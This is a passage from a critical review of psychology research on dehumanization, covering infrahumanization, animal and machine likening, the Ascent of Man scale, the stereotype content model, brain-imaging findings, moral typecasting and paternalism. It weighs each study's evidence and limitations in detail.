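| Least confounded list, primary | 59.2 | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

With the first list, the participants appeared to show a typical infrahumanization effect. With the second, they gave Christians nearly the same lead on both kinds of emotion, so the effect disappeared. The size of the lead also matched the kindness of the words quite closely, much as in the invented example. Where the words were close to neutral, at 48.9, Christians had almost no lead.

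This is the most persuasive evidence against the older studies, but it concerns one pair of groups and two extreme lists. The lists also differ in other ways, such as "contentment" being a primary emotion on one and a secondary emotion on the other. A reviewer also objected that kindness and pleasantness are so strongly correlated (r = 0.86) that studies which balanced one had roughly balanced the other. Bunce and colleagues replied that height and weight are strongly correlated too, yet some people are short and heavy. The reply is right in principle, and it is especially relevant here because the original argument relied on remorse and guilt, the kind of words for which the two ratings differ.

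### When one's own group has done the harm

Researchers also proposed that people infrahumanize their own group's victims to feel less guilty. In 2006 Castano and Giner-Sorolla reported that people attributed fewer human emotions to aliens if humans were responsible for killing many of them. Čehajić and colleagues later reported a similar effect among Serbs who were reminded of their group's responsibility for the genocide of Bosnian Muslims.

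Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, looked for the effect in three studies of 252 British people each. In the first, some participants read that climate change was harming the residents of Lagos, Nigeria, and that people in the UK were partly responsible. Others read that oil companies were to blame for the same harm, and a third group read about life in Lagos with no mention of harm. The second study used the same design with exploited textile workers, and the third used the Lagos scenario again, with 64 emotions instead of 16.

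Who was to blame made no detectable difference to how many human emotions participants attributed to the victims. In the first study, they rated Lagos residents' pleasant human emotions at 53.9 when the UK was responsible and 50.7 when oil companies were, and their unpleasant ones at 43.6 and 44.8. Participants who had read about the harm, regardless of who caused it, thought that the victims felt worse than participants who had not.

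The earlier findings were already weak. Responsibility should reduce the secondary emotions people attribute to an out-group more than the primary ones, but Čehajić and colleagues' two experiments didn't show this reliably (p = 0.08 and 0.83). Brennan and colleagues' results are good evidence that everyday complicity doesn't produce infrahumanization, but weaker evidence about atrocities, because someone who buys cheap clothes has much less to justify than someone whose group has committed genocide.

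### The reply from Vaes

Jeroen Vaes, lead author of the 2026 review, had worked with Leyens on the original research. In *Dehumanization after all* (2023), Vaes replied to a companion paper, *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (2021), in which Enock, Flavell and Tipper raised the same objection about personality traits such as civility and warmth.

Vaes objected to classifying a handful of words as human or non-human in advance. People disagree about which traits are human, and they judge the same trait as more human when they learn it is typical of their own group. So Vaes ran two experiments, each with about 130 UK residents. Every participant rated all 60 traits from the companion paper on how positive, how human, and how typical of UK nationals and of immigrants each one was. The first experiment contrasted "human" with "animal", and the second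 contrasted it with "robotic".

For each participant, Vaes correlated how typical of a group they thought each trait was with how human they thought it was, controlling for how positive the trait was. The correlation was higher for UK nationals than for immigrants in both experiments, by 0.68 standard deviations in the first and 0.28 in the second. But the correlations were tiny. In the first experiment, they averaged about 0.08 for UK nationals and −0.03 for immigrants.

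This is hard to explain as favoritism, because participants described immigrants more positively than their own group. The usual problem with remorse doesn't arise either, since calling a trait positive is much the same as thinking well of people who have it.

But the difference was larger for negative traits, and in the second experiment it came almost entirely from them. Vaes interprets this as people excusing their own group's flaws as "only human". These participants, most of whom leaned left, may instead have thought British people especially prone to distinctively human vices such as arrogance. Controlling for how positive a trait is wouldn't remove the effect of a stereotype about which vices a group has.

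### What survives

The basic observation that people credit out-groups with less compassion, remorse and hope than their own group still holds. Believing that a group feels little remorse is serious, whether or not one thinks of remorse as uniquely human, though calling this pattern "favoritism" can make it sound harmless.

Most of the research can't support the explanation that people withhold these emotions *because* the emotions are seen as human. Bunce and colleagues say they haven't disproved this explanation, and the "not dehumanization" in the title of Enock's paper seems too strong. In all 13 of those experiments, participants also placed the out-group lower on a picture scale of human evolution, even when the out-group was made up of people who had estimated dots differently. That scale may partly measure dislike too, but the results hardly show that people regard out-groups as equally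 human.

Infrahumanization and favoritism may operate together, as Ma and Parkinson (2025) suggest in *Effectiveness of Perceiving Normal and Extreme Outgroups' Bivalent Emotions in Reducing Infrahumanisation*. They had 88 British people rate either Uzbeks or drug addicts. Participants attributed unkind emotions more than kind ones mainly when animals share those emotions, and this pattern was stronger for drug addicts. However, the sample was small, Ma and Parkinson hadn't predicted the result, and they compared two out-groups with each other rather than with the participants' own group.

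Brennan and colleagues' third study has a similarly ambiguous result. The more participants considered an emotion uniquely human, the less they thought Lagos residents felt it, whether or not they had read about any harm. Pleasantness doesn't explain this, because it was unrelated to humanness across the 64 emotions. But nobody in the study rated British people. If those ratings would have shown the same pattern, it reflects only a belief that emotions such as disillusion are rarer than emotions such as fear. A weaker pattern for British people, with the emotions also matched for kindness, would give Leyens's theory the evidence that most of its founding studies couldn't provide.

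## Likening people to animals or to machines

Infrahumanization research compares people only with animals, since it treats an emotion as human if animals supposedly lack it. But people can also seem less than human by resembling machines. A clerk who recites rules in a flat voice clearly has language, reason and self-control, but can still come across as barely a person. Haslam based his dual model of dehumanization on this difference between seeming like an animal and seeming like a machine.

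### Two senses of humanness

According to the dual model, people use "human" in two senses. *Uniquely human* traits separate people from animals: refinement, civility, morality, self-control and higher reasoning. *Human nature* traits, which include warmth, emotion, curiosity and flexible thinking, are those people see as typical of humans or central to being one, even if animals have them too. Haslam compares them to a bird's wings, which are central to being a bird even though some other animals have wings.

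A trait can be human in one sense, both or neither. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, a summary by Haslam's own research group, gives an example of each:

| | Part of human nature | Not part of human nature |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniquely human** | imagination | politeness |
| **Not uniquely human** | curiosity | timidity |

In three studies from 2005, Haslam's group asked participants how far various personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. The two sets of average ratings were either unrelated or negatively correlated. Participants also thought that uniquely human traits appear later in life and vary more between people, whereas they saw human-nature traits as universal and deep-rooted. So people can distinguish the two senses of humanness when a researcher asks about each, but the studies don't show that they do so when judging a stranger or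 a foreign group.

People who seem to lack uniquely human traits come across as coarse, impulsive, unintelligent and perhaps childlike or amoral. Haslam calls this animalistic dehumanization, and it is familiar from racist caricatures and propaganda that likens people to vermin. In mechanistic dehumanization, people seem to lack human nature and come across as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, like objects or robots. Thomas Szasz, for example, accused psychiatry of treating people as defective machines.

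Haslam also expected the two forms to involve different emotions. In this account, people who liken others to animals look down on them with disgust and contempt, whereas people who liken others to machines feel distant from them and indifferent. Someone can do both at once, as in Haslam's example of violent pornography, which treats women as objects and also degrades them.

The best evidence for separating the two forms comes from groups that people dehumanize in opposite ways. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) describes two such studies. In one, Anglo-Australians credited ethnic Chinese people with less human nature than their own group but with more uniquely human traits. In the other, Italians denied uniquely human traits to Haitians and human nature to the Japanese. The more they dehumanized either group in this way, the less willing they were to help earthquake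 victims from that country.

The two forms are not always distinct. Kteily and colleagues had 160 Americans rate Arabs and Americans on two lists of ten traits, one for each form, with no traits in common. The two dehumanization scores correlated at 0.73. Some of that correlation could come from participants who rated Americans higher on everything. But when another sample rated members of ISIS directly on how animal-like and how machine-like they were, those ratings correlated at 0.72. People who hate a group enough may not much care whether they compare it to animals or to machines.

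### Artists and businesspeople

Haslam's group also thought that people liken others to animals or machines without noticing. Loughnan and Haslam (2007) tested this in *Animals and androids* with a go/no-go association task. Words flash up on a screen, and participants press a key only if a word belongs to either of two named categories, such as artists and animals. People do better when they already associate the two categories, and they have to answer too quickly to censor themselves.

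Loughnan and Haslam studied two groups with opposite stereotypes. Artists are supposedly spirited but unrestrained, and businesspeople are supposedly rational but cold. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Do I Hate Thee?* lists some of the words used in the study, such as "easel" for artists, "briefcase" for business, "platypus" for animals and "software" for machines. As predicted, participants associated artists more with animals than with machines, and more with human-nature traits than with uniquely human ones. They associated businesspeople more with machines and with uniquely human traits.

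The task compares associations with each other, so it can't show that anyone thinks artists are less than human. Some of the links may also exist because the things are often found together, as briefcases and software are in offices. The associations with traits avoid that problem, but they could be ordinary stereotypes of artists and businesspeople that have nothing to do with humanness.

Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010), in *Afterimages of savages*, found that Australians associated indigenous and other traditional peoples with animals and children more readily than they did people from industrialized societies. The participants also credited traditional peoples with fewer uniquely human attributes. Colonial writers had openly portrayed such peoples as savages, but Saminaden and colleagues doubted that their participants consciously held this view.

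### Two meanings of "agency"

In-Mind points out that the dual model resembles the two-dimensional map of minds. Agency supposedly separates humans from animals, as uniquely human traits do, and experience separates humans from robots, as human nature traits do. In Haslam's terms, the infant on that map therefore resembles an animal.

"Agency" means different things in the two literatures. In mind perception, it is the capacity to plan, think and exercise self-control. Haslam uses it for acting from one's own will rather than being controlled by outside causes, and lists it under human nature. A robot can therefore have the first kind of agency without the second. Studies by Weisman and colleagues give some support to Haslam's classification, since participants grouped free will with hunger and pain rather than with remembering things and pursuing goals.

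The two schemes match less well on emotions. In the original mind perception survey, embarrassment belonged to experience, but infrahumanization researchers treat it as uniquely human. Denying a group embarrassment would therefore liken it to robots under the first scheme and to animals under the second.

### The Ascent of Man scale

Trait ratings and reaction times measure dehumanization indirectly, and Kteily and colleagues thought that they missed its blatant forms. Some football fans, for example, throw bananas at Black players. The researchers therefore designed a scale on which people rate humanness outright. Kteily told Kellogg Insight, in *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others*, that they wanted "no two ways about what's going on here".

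Respondents see the "Ascent of Man" picture, five silhouettes ranging from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. They read that some people seem highly evolved while others seem "no different than lower animals". They then move a slider to show how evolved they consider the average member of each group on a list. The researchers convert each slider position to a score from 0 to 100 and usually subtract the out-group's score from the in-group's.

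These are some of the scores that 172 Americans gave in the first study:

| Group | Average | A quarter of respondents gave this or less | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | 91.9 | 90 | 100 |
| Americans | 91.5 | 87 | 100 |
| Japanese people | 91.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Chinese people | 88.4 | 83 | 100 |
| Mexican immigrants | 83.7 | 75 | 100 |
| Arabs | 80.9 | 70 | 97.5 |
| Muslims | 77.6 | 60 | 91 |

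A minority of respondents pulled the averages down with much lower ratings. At least half of the respondents put Mexican immigrants at the very top of the scale, and at least half put Arabs within a few points of it. Other groups fared worse. A representative sample of 906 Hungarians rated the Roma an average of 29 points below Hungarians, and Americans rated members of ISIS 37 points below Americans.

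The instructions apparently didn't produce these ratings, even though they practically invite people to call others animals. When Kteily and colleagues showed 96 Americans the scale with no instructions at all, Muslims averaged 77.5, almost exactly as before. Johnson (2023) found that rewording the instructions made no difference, even when they described the scale as a measure of blatant dehumanization. However, *Salience Matters* found that a group's score depends partly on which other groups appear on the list. Comparing scores within a study is therefore safer than treating a score of 80 as meaningful in itself.

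Kteily and colleagues ran seven studies in the United States, Britain and Hungary. Most tested whether the Ascent scale predicted anything that dislike and subtler measures didn't, and it usually did. Hungarians who rated the Roma as less evolved wanted to spend less on integrating them and were more supportive of discriminating against them in schools, jobs and housing. The standardized coefficient, where 0 means no link, had a size of 0.35 for both outcomes, compared with about 0.12 for infrahumanization. The Ascent results held after the researchers accounted for how warmly participants felt toward the Roma.

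The American results were similar but less consistent. People who rated Arabs as less evolved wanted to give them fewer visas, even after the researchers accounted for prejudice. They also donated less to civilian victims of drone strikes, but that link weakened or disappeared after the same adjustment.

The Ascent scale predicted better than its rivals partly because its scores were more stable, an advantage that has little to do with what it measures. Scores that fluctuate more or less at random can't predict much. When 57 participants rated Arabs again four months later, their old and new Ascent scores correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.46 for infrahumanization, 0.24 for human-nature traits and −0.02 for uniquely human traits.

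Researchers include unpleasant traits in the trait scores so that the scores don't just measure liking. The list of uniquely human traits contained "rude", "ignorant" and "hardhearted", so someone who called Arabs hardhearted was scored as attributing humanness to them. Yet in the study of ISIS, Kteily and colleagues counted "barbaric, cold-hearted" as a sign of animalistic dehumanization.

In that study, low Ascent ratings of ISIS correlated most with seeing its members as immature and irresponsible (r = 0.43) or irrational (0.41). They correlated less with seeing them as lacking emotion and warmth (0.22) and hardly at all with seeing them as passive. The scale thus mostly measures the animalistic form of dehumanization, as expected, since its picture doesn't include a robot. Ascent ratings, like trait ratings, may therefore reflect a low estimate of someone's abilities rather than dehumanization.

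### Apes, demons and gods

In the United States, defenders of slavery likened Black people to apes. Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Not Yet Human*, found that the association persists. They flashed Black or White faces too briefly for participants to notice, then showed them degraded drawings of animals that gradually became clearer. Participants recognized apes sooner after Black faces than after White ones, regardless of their racial attitudes. The researchers also found that Philadelphia newspaper articles used more ape-related words about Black defendants eligible for the death penalty than about White ones.

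People can know a racist image without endorsing it, so the experiment is better evidence of what people have learned from American culture than of what they believe. Other researchers have also failed to replicate many experiments that used subliminal images or words, though the newspaper finding doesn't depend on that method.

People are also likened to demons, which fit neither the animal nor the machine category. Haslam describes a theory by Daniel Bar-Tal in which people deny an enemy's humanity by comparing the enemy to subhuman creatures or to evil superhuman ones, such as demons and monsters. *The Chain of Being* (Brandt and Reyna, 2011) ranks gods, humans, animals and demons, from top to bottom, on a single moral ladder. People move up the ladder through virtue and down it through vice.

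The ladder can place the brilliant conspirators depicted in Nazi propaganda, because a demon can be much cleverer than a human and still rank below an animal for being evil. In the Ascent picture, by contrast, the figures become smarter and more civilized together, so a respondent can't rate a group as clever but wicked. However, the ladder has no obvious rung for a machine, because a machine is neither good nor evil.

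### Whether people mean it

Someone who drags the slider toward the ape may just be insulting the group, as people do when they call a greedy man a pig. They may have no opinion about how evolved the group is.

Some of Kteily and colleagues' own results support this objection. About two weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, Americans rated Arabs 15.6 points below Americans. The gap had been 10.8 points in samples from two months before the attack, and it was 10.1 in samples from six months after. But most of the increase came from higher ratings of Americans. Participants cannot have believed that Americans had evolved since February, so some were presumably using the slider to express solidarity. However, those who blamed Islamic terrorism for the attack did rate Arabs lower.

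Another result is harder to explain if participants were only insulting ISIS. Participants in the ISIS study divided a fund between two ways of fighting extremism in American Muslim communities: building schools and libraries, or increasing police surveillance. Those who had rated ISIS as less evolved gave more to surveillance, even after the researchers accounted for how coldly they felt toward the group. Kteily and colleagues reasoned that people who see others as animals will think education is wasted on them. But people who see extremists as irrational human beings might also think education is wasted on them.

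In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, Markowitz and Slovic (2021) asked 672 Americans directly how human they considered illegal immigrants. Half answered with a slider, and the other half clicked on one of five figures that ranged from less to more evolved. The researchers expected clicking to make people think harder. The average rating was 91% of fully human with the slider and 96% with clicking. Deliberation may explain the difference, but so may the format, since someone with mild reservations could move the slider down one notch out of eight but otherwise had to click on a less evolved figure.

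Markowitz and Slovic then asked the 125 people who had rated illegal immigrants as less than fully human to explain their ratings. Among the Republicans in this group, 86% agreed that illegal immigrants needed punishment to teach them a lesson, but only 51% agreed that illegal immigrants were inferior to other people, as did only 14% of the Democrats. Markowitz and Slovic concluded that many of the ratings reflected dislike or a belief that immigrants deserved harsh treatment, as well as a belief that they were less human. However, some participants may have softened their views out of discomfort, because the question began by telling them that they had just judged illegal immigrants to be "less than human".

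Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, asked 1,180 people in several countries who had rated a group 70 or less, in more neutral terms, whether they meant the rating literally or metaphorically. 59% chose literally and 41% metaphorically. The 59% is a large share, given that many critics doubt anyone holds such a belief. But the literal option was worded as believing "in some sense" that the group was truly less than human, so people could have chosen it whether they were thinking of another species or of a lack of basic decency.

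## When weakness brings protection, pity or contempt

A low rating on the Ascent scale is a poor guide to how people feel about a group. In *Denying Humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) had 24 adults from the Boston area rate ten groups on a 0-to-20 version of the scale and also rate how much they liked each one. On the Ascent scale, homeless people averaged 15.8, toddlers about 11, puppies 6.4 and rats 4.0. Participants liked puppies most, just ahead of Americans, and rats least.

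The stereotype content model is the best-known attempt to explain why people protect some of those they consider less capable and despise others.

### Warmth and competence

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that people who meet a stranger want to know what the stranger intends and whether the stranger can carry it out. The model calls good intentions "warmth" and the ability to carry out intentions "competence". Competence is close to what mind perception researchers call agency. Waytz and colleagues also match warmth with experience, but less closely, since someone can feel pain intensely and still wish others ill.

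Fiske and colleagues proposed that people infer a group's competence from its status, assuming that groups with money and good jobs have earned them. People infer warmth from competition, so a group seems cold if it appears to take jobs, power or public money from everyone else. People typically admire groups that seem warm and competent, envy those that seem competent but cold, pity those that seem warm but incompetent, and feel contempt for those that seem neither.

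A group can be weak and still be seen as a competitor. Welfare recipients don't threaten anyone's status, but other people may resent the money they receive. Fiske and colleagues also drew on an older theory of blame, in which people pity those who couldn't have prevented their misfortune and get angry at those who could have. Two groups that seem equally incapable can therefore arouse very different feelings.

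In one survey, 148 students in Massachusetts rated 25 groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "capable" and "sincere". In another, 55 students rated the emotions that the groups arouse. Both surveys asked how American society views each group, to make students less likely to give the polite answer. These are the averages for four clusters of groups:

| Groups | Competence | Warmth | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
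|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class people, Christians, Whites, women, students | 3.78 | 3.79 | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Rich people, professionals, educated people, Asians, Jews, men | 4.29 | 3.23 | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Elderly, disabled and intellectually disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Poor people, homeless people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |

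Elderly and disabled people scored about as low on competence as poor and homeless people, and the small difference wasn't statistically reliable. But elderly and disabled people scored 1.3 points higher on warmth and attracted much less contempt.

The model didn't predict how much pity poor and homeless people would get. Contempt distinguishes them from the other groups, but respondents rated society's pity for them almost a full point higher than its contempt. People may feel purer contempt for groups that seem actively malicious. Drug dealers scored only 1.45 for warmth, so far below everyone else that Fiske and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

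A small Belgian survey comes closer to isolating what separates pity from contempt. In *The good, the bad, and the in-between*, Delplanque and Van Overwalle (2026) had 30 people rate 26 groups in Dutch to choose groups for a brain-scanning experiment. Participants rated "the poor" 2.15 for competence and 3.42 for warmth. They rated *doppers*, a derogatory word for people who supposedly exploit unemployment benefits, 2.07 and 2.39. The insult presumably explains much of the gap in warmth, but it implies cheating rather than stupidity, and it hardly changed how competent participants thought the group was.

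Perceived status predicts judgements of competence better than perceived competition predicts judgements of warmth. Across the groups in the student survey, status correlated with competence at 0.98, so high that respondents may have treated the two as the same thing. Fiske and colleagues reply that people could have thought the rich were merely lucky or dishonest, but didn't. Competition correlated with warmth at −0.64. Both figures compare group averages, which hide disagreement between individuals. Within one person's answers, the typical correlation was 0.88 between status and competence, but only −0.31 between competition and warmth. In an earlier survey of 73 students, more than a quarter showed no sign of the expected link between competition and coldness.

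That is a problem, because the link with competition is supposed to determine whether a weak group gets pity or contempt. The surveys also can't show which judgement comes first, since people may dislike a group for some other reason and then decide that it is taking their money.

### From emotion to treatment

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map*, extended the model from feelings to behavior. They distinguished active treatment, such as helping or harassing, from passive treatment, such as associating or neglecting. Perceived warmth mainly affects active treatment, so people help groups that seem warm and harass groups that seem cold. Perceived competence mainly affects passive treatment, so people associate with groups that seem competent and neglect those that don't.

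Pitied groups therefore get both help and neglect. People in a town might raise money for a care home but rarely visit it and never ask the residents how they want it run. This can happen without hostility. To the townspeople, the residents seem to deserve help but to have little to offer as friends, colleagues or advisers.

People both exclude and attack groups that seem cold and incompetent. They will do business with groups they envy, but may also attack them. People therefore neglect groups that seem incompetent whether or not those groups seem warm, but seeming warm brings a group active help instead of active harm.

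Cuddy and colleagues tested this in two correlational studies with 616 people, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350. Emotions were better than stereotypes at predicting how people were inclined to behave. That fits the survey's finding that poor and homeless people attract both pity and contempt, since cities run shelters and also clear encampments. But the map is less useful for prediction when a group arouses both emotions, because it doesn't specify which will have the stronger effect. The studies also relied on reported behavioral tendencies, and someone who says that people tend to help the disabled may be describing a norm that few of them follow.

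### A weaker response in the brain

People who regard a group as cold and incompetent might also think less about what its members think and feel. Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, looked for signs of this in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that usually responds more when someone thinks about people than about objects. Ten Princeton undergraduates viewed 48 photographs in a scanner, showing people from eight groups, two for each combination of warmth and competence. After each photograph, they chose whether they felt mostly pride, envy, pity or disgust. Twelve students did the same task with pictures of objects, including a sports car and an overflowing toilet.

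Activity in the region rose above the researchers' threshold when participants saw photographs of athletes, rich people and disabled people, among others, but not when they saw homeless people or drug addicts. The objects didn't raise it above the threshold either, apart from a small response to enviable ones. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may perceive the most extreme out-groups as less than human.

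Ten people is a very small sample, but later studies have found the weaker response again. Harris and Fiske report replicating it in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*. Bruneau and colleagues report that Krendl independently obtained the same result in 2016 with groups such as homeless people and businessmen. Vaes and colleagues cite a similar finding that men with hostile sexist attitudes showed a weaker response to sexualized women.

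However, when Harris and Fiske examined the area that had responded to all three other kinds of photograph, they found that photographs of homeless people and addicts raised activity there too, though more weakly (t = 2.79, compared with 3.55 for elderly and disabled people). With ten participants, 2.79 is not statistically significant at the researchers' 1% threshold but would be at the 5% threshold that most psychologists use. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the researchers had selected the area for its strong response to the other groups.

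In one test, Harris and Fiske compared each kind of photograph with the average of the other three. Neither the pitied groups, elderly and disabled people, nor the groups that evoked disgust produced any extra activity. Few people would conclude from this that the students saw elderly people as less than human.

Harris and Fiske used only pictures of homeless people and addicts that had made other students feel more disgust than pity, so the results may apply to particularly repellent images of homeless people more than to homeless people in general. Even with these pictures, participants in the scanner chose disgust only 64% of the time.

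The biggest difficulty is interpreting the signal, because the medial prefrontal cortex does more than detect humanity. When Bruneau and colleagues scanned participants rating the ten groups, activity very close to the spot Harris and Fiske had identified rose with how similar participants thought a group was to themselves, not with how evolved they thought it was. Princeton students may simply have felt they had little in common with drug addicts. However, the result from Bruneau and colleagues appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold, and their participants were making deliberate ratings. The researchers accept that the weaker response to photographs could still reflect a subtler form of dehumanization.

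Waytz and colleagues describe another study in which a lower part of the same region was less active when people thought about their future preferences than about their present ones. Nobody would infer from this reduced activity that people dehumanize their future selves.

People can also explain behavior by an inner disposition without much activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. In Harris and Fiske's *The Brooms in Fantasia* (2008), 12 students read about events such as pens rolling off tables, and about how often such events happened. When the information suggested that a particular object was unusual, participants attributed the event to the object 71% of the time. They did so without significant medial prefrontal activity, which usually accompanies such judgements about people. Attributing a tendency to roll off tables is different from attributing thoughts or feelings, so the result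 is only suggestive. But Delplanque and Van Overwalle also cite a study in which groups that arouse disgust engaged other brain areas involved in thinking about people. Little activity in one region therefore doesn't show that an observer has stopped thinking about someone's mind.

Delplanque and Van Overwalle's experiment didn't produce the pattern they expected from Harris and Fiske's work. They looked for brain areas that respond less when the same group comes up twice in a row, a sign that the brain stores a stable representation of that group. They predicted this reduced response in the medial prefrontal cortex for all groups except those seen as cold and incompetent. They found it in a different region, for the rich and the poor. It was absent for welfare recipients, but also for military people, whom Belgians rated as warm and competent. This counts only slightly against Harris and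 Fiske's finding, because the method addresses a different question and each comparison used just 15 people.

The scans are reasonable evidence that people respond differently to photographs of homeless people and addicts. But the scans can't show whether viewers deny that the person has a full mind, don't bother to think about it, or find the person unfamiliar. Not bothering to think about the person's mind would be closer to the neglect that Cuddy and colleagues describe than to a belief that homeless people are animals.

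### Moral typecasting

Whether a weak person gets pity or contempt also depends on whether others blame them. In 2009 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people understand moral events through a template with two roles, moral agent and moral patient. Once people have cast someone in one role, they find it harder to see that person in the other, an effect Gray and Wegner called moral typecasting.

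As Waytz and colleagues summarize the theory, people overlook the feelings of moral agents, so villains seem insensitive to pain, and overlook the agency of moral patients, so victims seem blameless. The theory's oddest prediction is that people should think heroes suffer less, and be more willing to hurt them, because heroes are also moral agents. Among the results of seven studies, Gray and Wegner reported that people were willing to inflict more pain on those who did good than on those who had done nothing notable.

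In one of the simpler experiments, participants read about an adult or a baby who caused harm by knocking over a tray of glasses, and held the adult more responsible. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, repeated the experiment with thousands of people and found an effect at least as large as the original. The replication is solid, but it tests the least surprising part of the theory. People who know what babies are like would blame the adult more even if they had no tendency to sort people into agents and patients. The prediction about heroes is a much better test because it doesn't follow from common sense.

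Typecasting theory is less successful at explaining how people see wrongdoers. If doing harm makes someone seem more like an agent, people should credit wrongdoers with at least as much capacity to think and plan as anyone else. But in 2016 Mansur Khamitov, Jeff Rotman and Jared Piazza reported six studies in which participants attributed less agency to people who had done harm than to people who hadn't. Participants also thought the wrongdoers deserved less moral concern. Dehumanization researchers would expect both results. Typecasting could still be right if it applies only to blame and not to general mental ability, but it would then explain less.

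In the original mind perception survey, ordinary adults ranked highest in both agency and the capacity to suffer, and being unable to plan didn't make the man in a vegetative state seem especially sensitive to pain. So people don't generally see those with less agency as more able to suffer. If they do typecast others as either agents or sufferers, it probably depends on the role a person is playing in a particular event.

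Typecasting theory implies that people who see someone as a victim will notice that person's suffering and be slow to blame them. It doesn't imply that people protect weak minds, because there are two gaps between that conclusion and the theory.

An observer can consider someone weak and incapable but still see them as the wrongdoer rather than the victim. For example, people who call others *doppers* are accusing them of taking advantage of everyone else. Waytz and colleagues mention a much worse case, in which parents believe that their infant misbehaved on purpose and abuse it in retaliation. Most adults would see an infant as a moral patient, but even its extreme weakness doesn't protect it from a parent who thinks it is crying out of spite.

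The other gap is between recognizing suffering and caring about it. A torturer has to believe that the victim feels pain, or the torture would have no point. Respondents in the emotion survey thought that society pities homeless people, which presumably involves recognizing that they suffer, but also feels more contempt for them than for any other group. People who see that someone can suffer have a reason to be kind, but they may have stronger reasons not to be, such as anger or the burden of helping.

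Typecasting and the stereotype content model fit together fairly well. A group that seems warm but incompetent is easy to see as a victim, because it appears to intend no harm and to have little control over its situation. A group that seems cold and incompetent is harder to typecast, since it appears both to suffer and to be at fault. That might be why respondents associated it with both pity and contempt, although neither Fiske and colleagues nor Gray and Wegner tested this explanation.

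### The price of protection

People who do get pity are harmed in other ways. Waytz and colleagues argue that denying a group competence and self-control gives others license "to contain them against their will" and take away their rights. This is the basic problem with paternalism, which limits people's choices for their own supposed good and can do them serious harm even when the paternalist sincerely wishes them well.

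Fiske and colleagues point out that Europeans justified colonialism and Americans justified slavery by portraying non-White people as warm, simple folk who needed guidance from a superior culture. Bruneau and colleagues connect the idea that favored native peoples were savages in need of "civilizing" with the forced removal of their children to Western boarding schools. In the stereotype content model, these were pitied groups. Being seen as warm may have spared them some open hostility, but it didn't protect their freedom or their families.

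It is sometimes right to override a person's choices, as when a parent stops a toddler from running into traffic. The toddler doesn't understand cars, the parent does, and the arrangement ends as the child grows up. Paternalism toward adults often lacks all of these features. The protector may be wrong about what the other person understands or wants, and the protection may never end. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a protector who thinks that someone can't judge their own interests will tend to discount their complaints. For example, if an elderly woman insists that she can live alone, her family may take this as a sign that she doesn't understand her condition.

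Something as minor as an accent can affect how competent a person seems. Fiske and colleagues cite research in which listeners judged people with nonstandard accents, such as Scottish accents in Britain, to be friendlier but less competent. Older people are similarly stereotyped as kind but muddled. Simplifying one's speech can show respect when the listener needs it, as a child does. But a retired engineer has good reason to feel insulted when someone speaks to her in the same slow, cheerful sentences because she is 80, even if the speaker means well.

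The kindness may also depend on deference. Fiske and colleagues argue that dominant groups like subordinate groups partly for the qualities that keep them subordinate, and only while those groups pose no threat. Stereotypes of women provide some evidence. In the survey of 73 students, housewives scored about 1.5 points higher on warmth than on competence. Feminists scored 1.0 point higher on competence than on warmth, and businesswomen 0.9. Women who competed with men or objected to women's position apparently gained respect but lost affection.

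This evidence is indirect because the survey compared stereotypes of different kinds of women rather than following women who stopped deferring. Businesswomen might also seem colder because people associate business with coldness, whoever does it. But the pattern also appears in views of older people, who seem warmer to others when they behave incompetently. This gives people who depend on others' goodwill a reason to seem more helpless than they are.

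Help on these terms is still much better than contempt, and someone who can't get dressed without assistance may reasonably accept some condescension along with it. But people who rely on pity risk losing it when they ask for more money, or for a say in how others treat them. The stereotype content model implies that they will then start to look like competitors and so seem less warm. If they also come to seem more competent, as businesswomen did, they may at least be envied instead of pitied. Otherwise they will have lost their perceived warmth, which was all that distinguished them from the groups people despise.

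## How perceived intelligence affects moral concern

People may feel pity or contempt for groups that seem incompetent, depending partly on how well-meaning those groups seem. But people might also care less about a being simply because they think it is less intelligent. This is hard to test because beings that seem less intelligent usually differ in other ways. An ant seems less intelligent than a chimpanzee, but it also seems less able to suffer and less like a person. Researchers have therefore often asked people about imaginary aliens, whose minds can be described in any way the researchers choose.

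Philosophers disagree about which mental capacities should matter for moral concern. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians based it on the capacity to suffer, whereas Immanuel Kant based it on rationality. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue that each tradition reflects part of what ordinary people think, since people's moral judgements depend on both experience and agency.

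### Intelligence and the capacity to suffer

In one experiment in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016), 59 Americans read about "trablans", fictional plant-eating animals that scientists had discovered on another planet. Half read that trablans use tools and memorize patterns, and the other half read that they often fail to learn even simple rules. In the story, the scientists had enough food but were considering eating trablans to make it last longer. Among participants who read about intelligent trablans, 93.5% voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7% of the others. They also rated the animals' moral standing 0.84 standard deviations higher, a large effect.

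Intelligence clearly made a difference, though most people wanted to spare the unintelligent trablans too. But the descriptions didn't mention pain, so participants may have assumed that the cleverer animals could suffer more.

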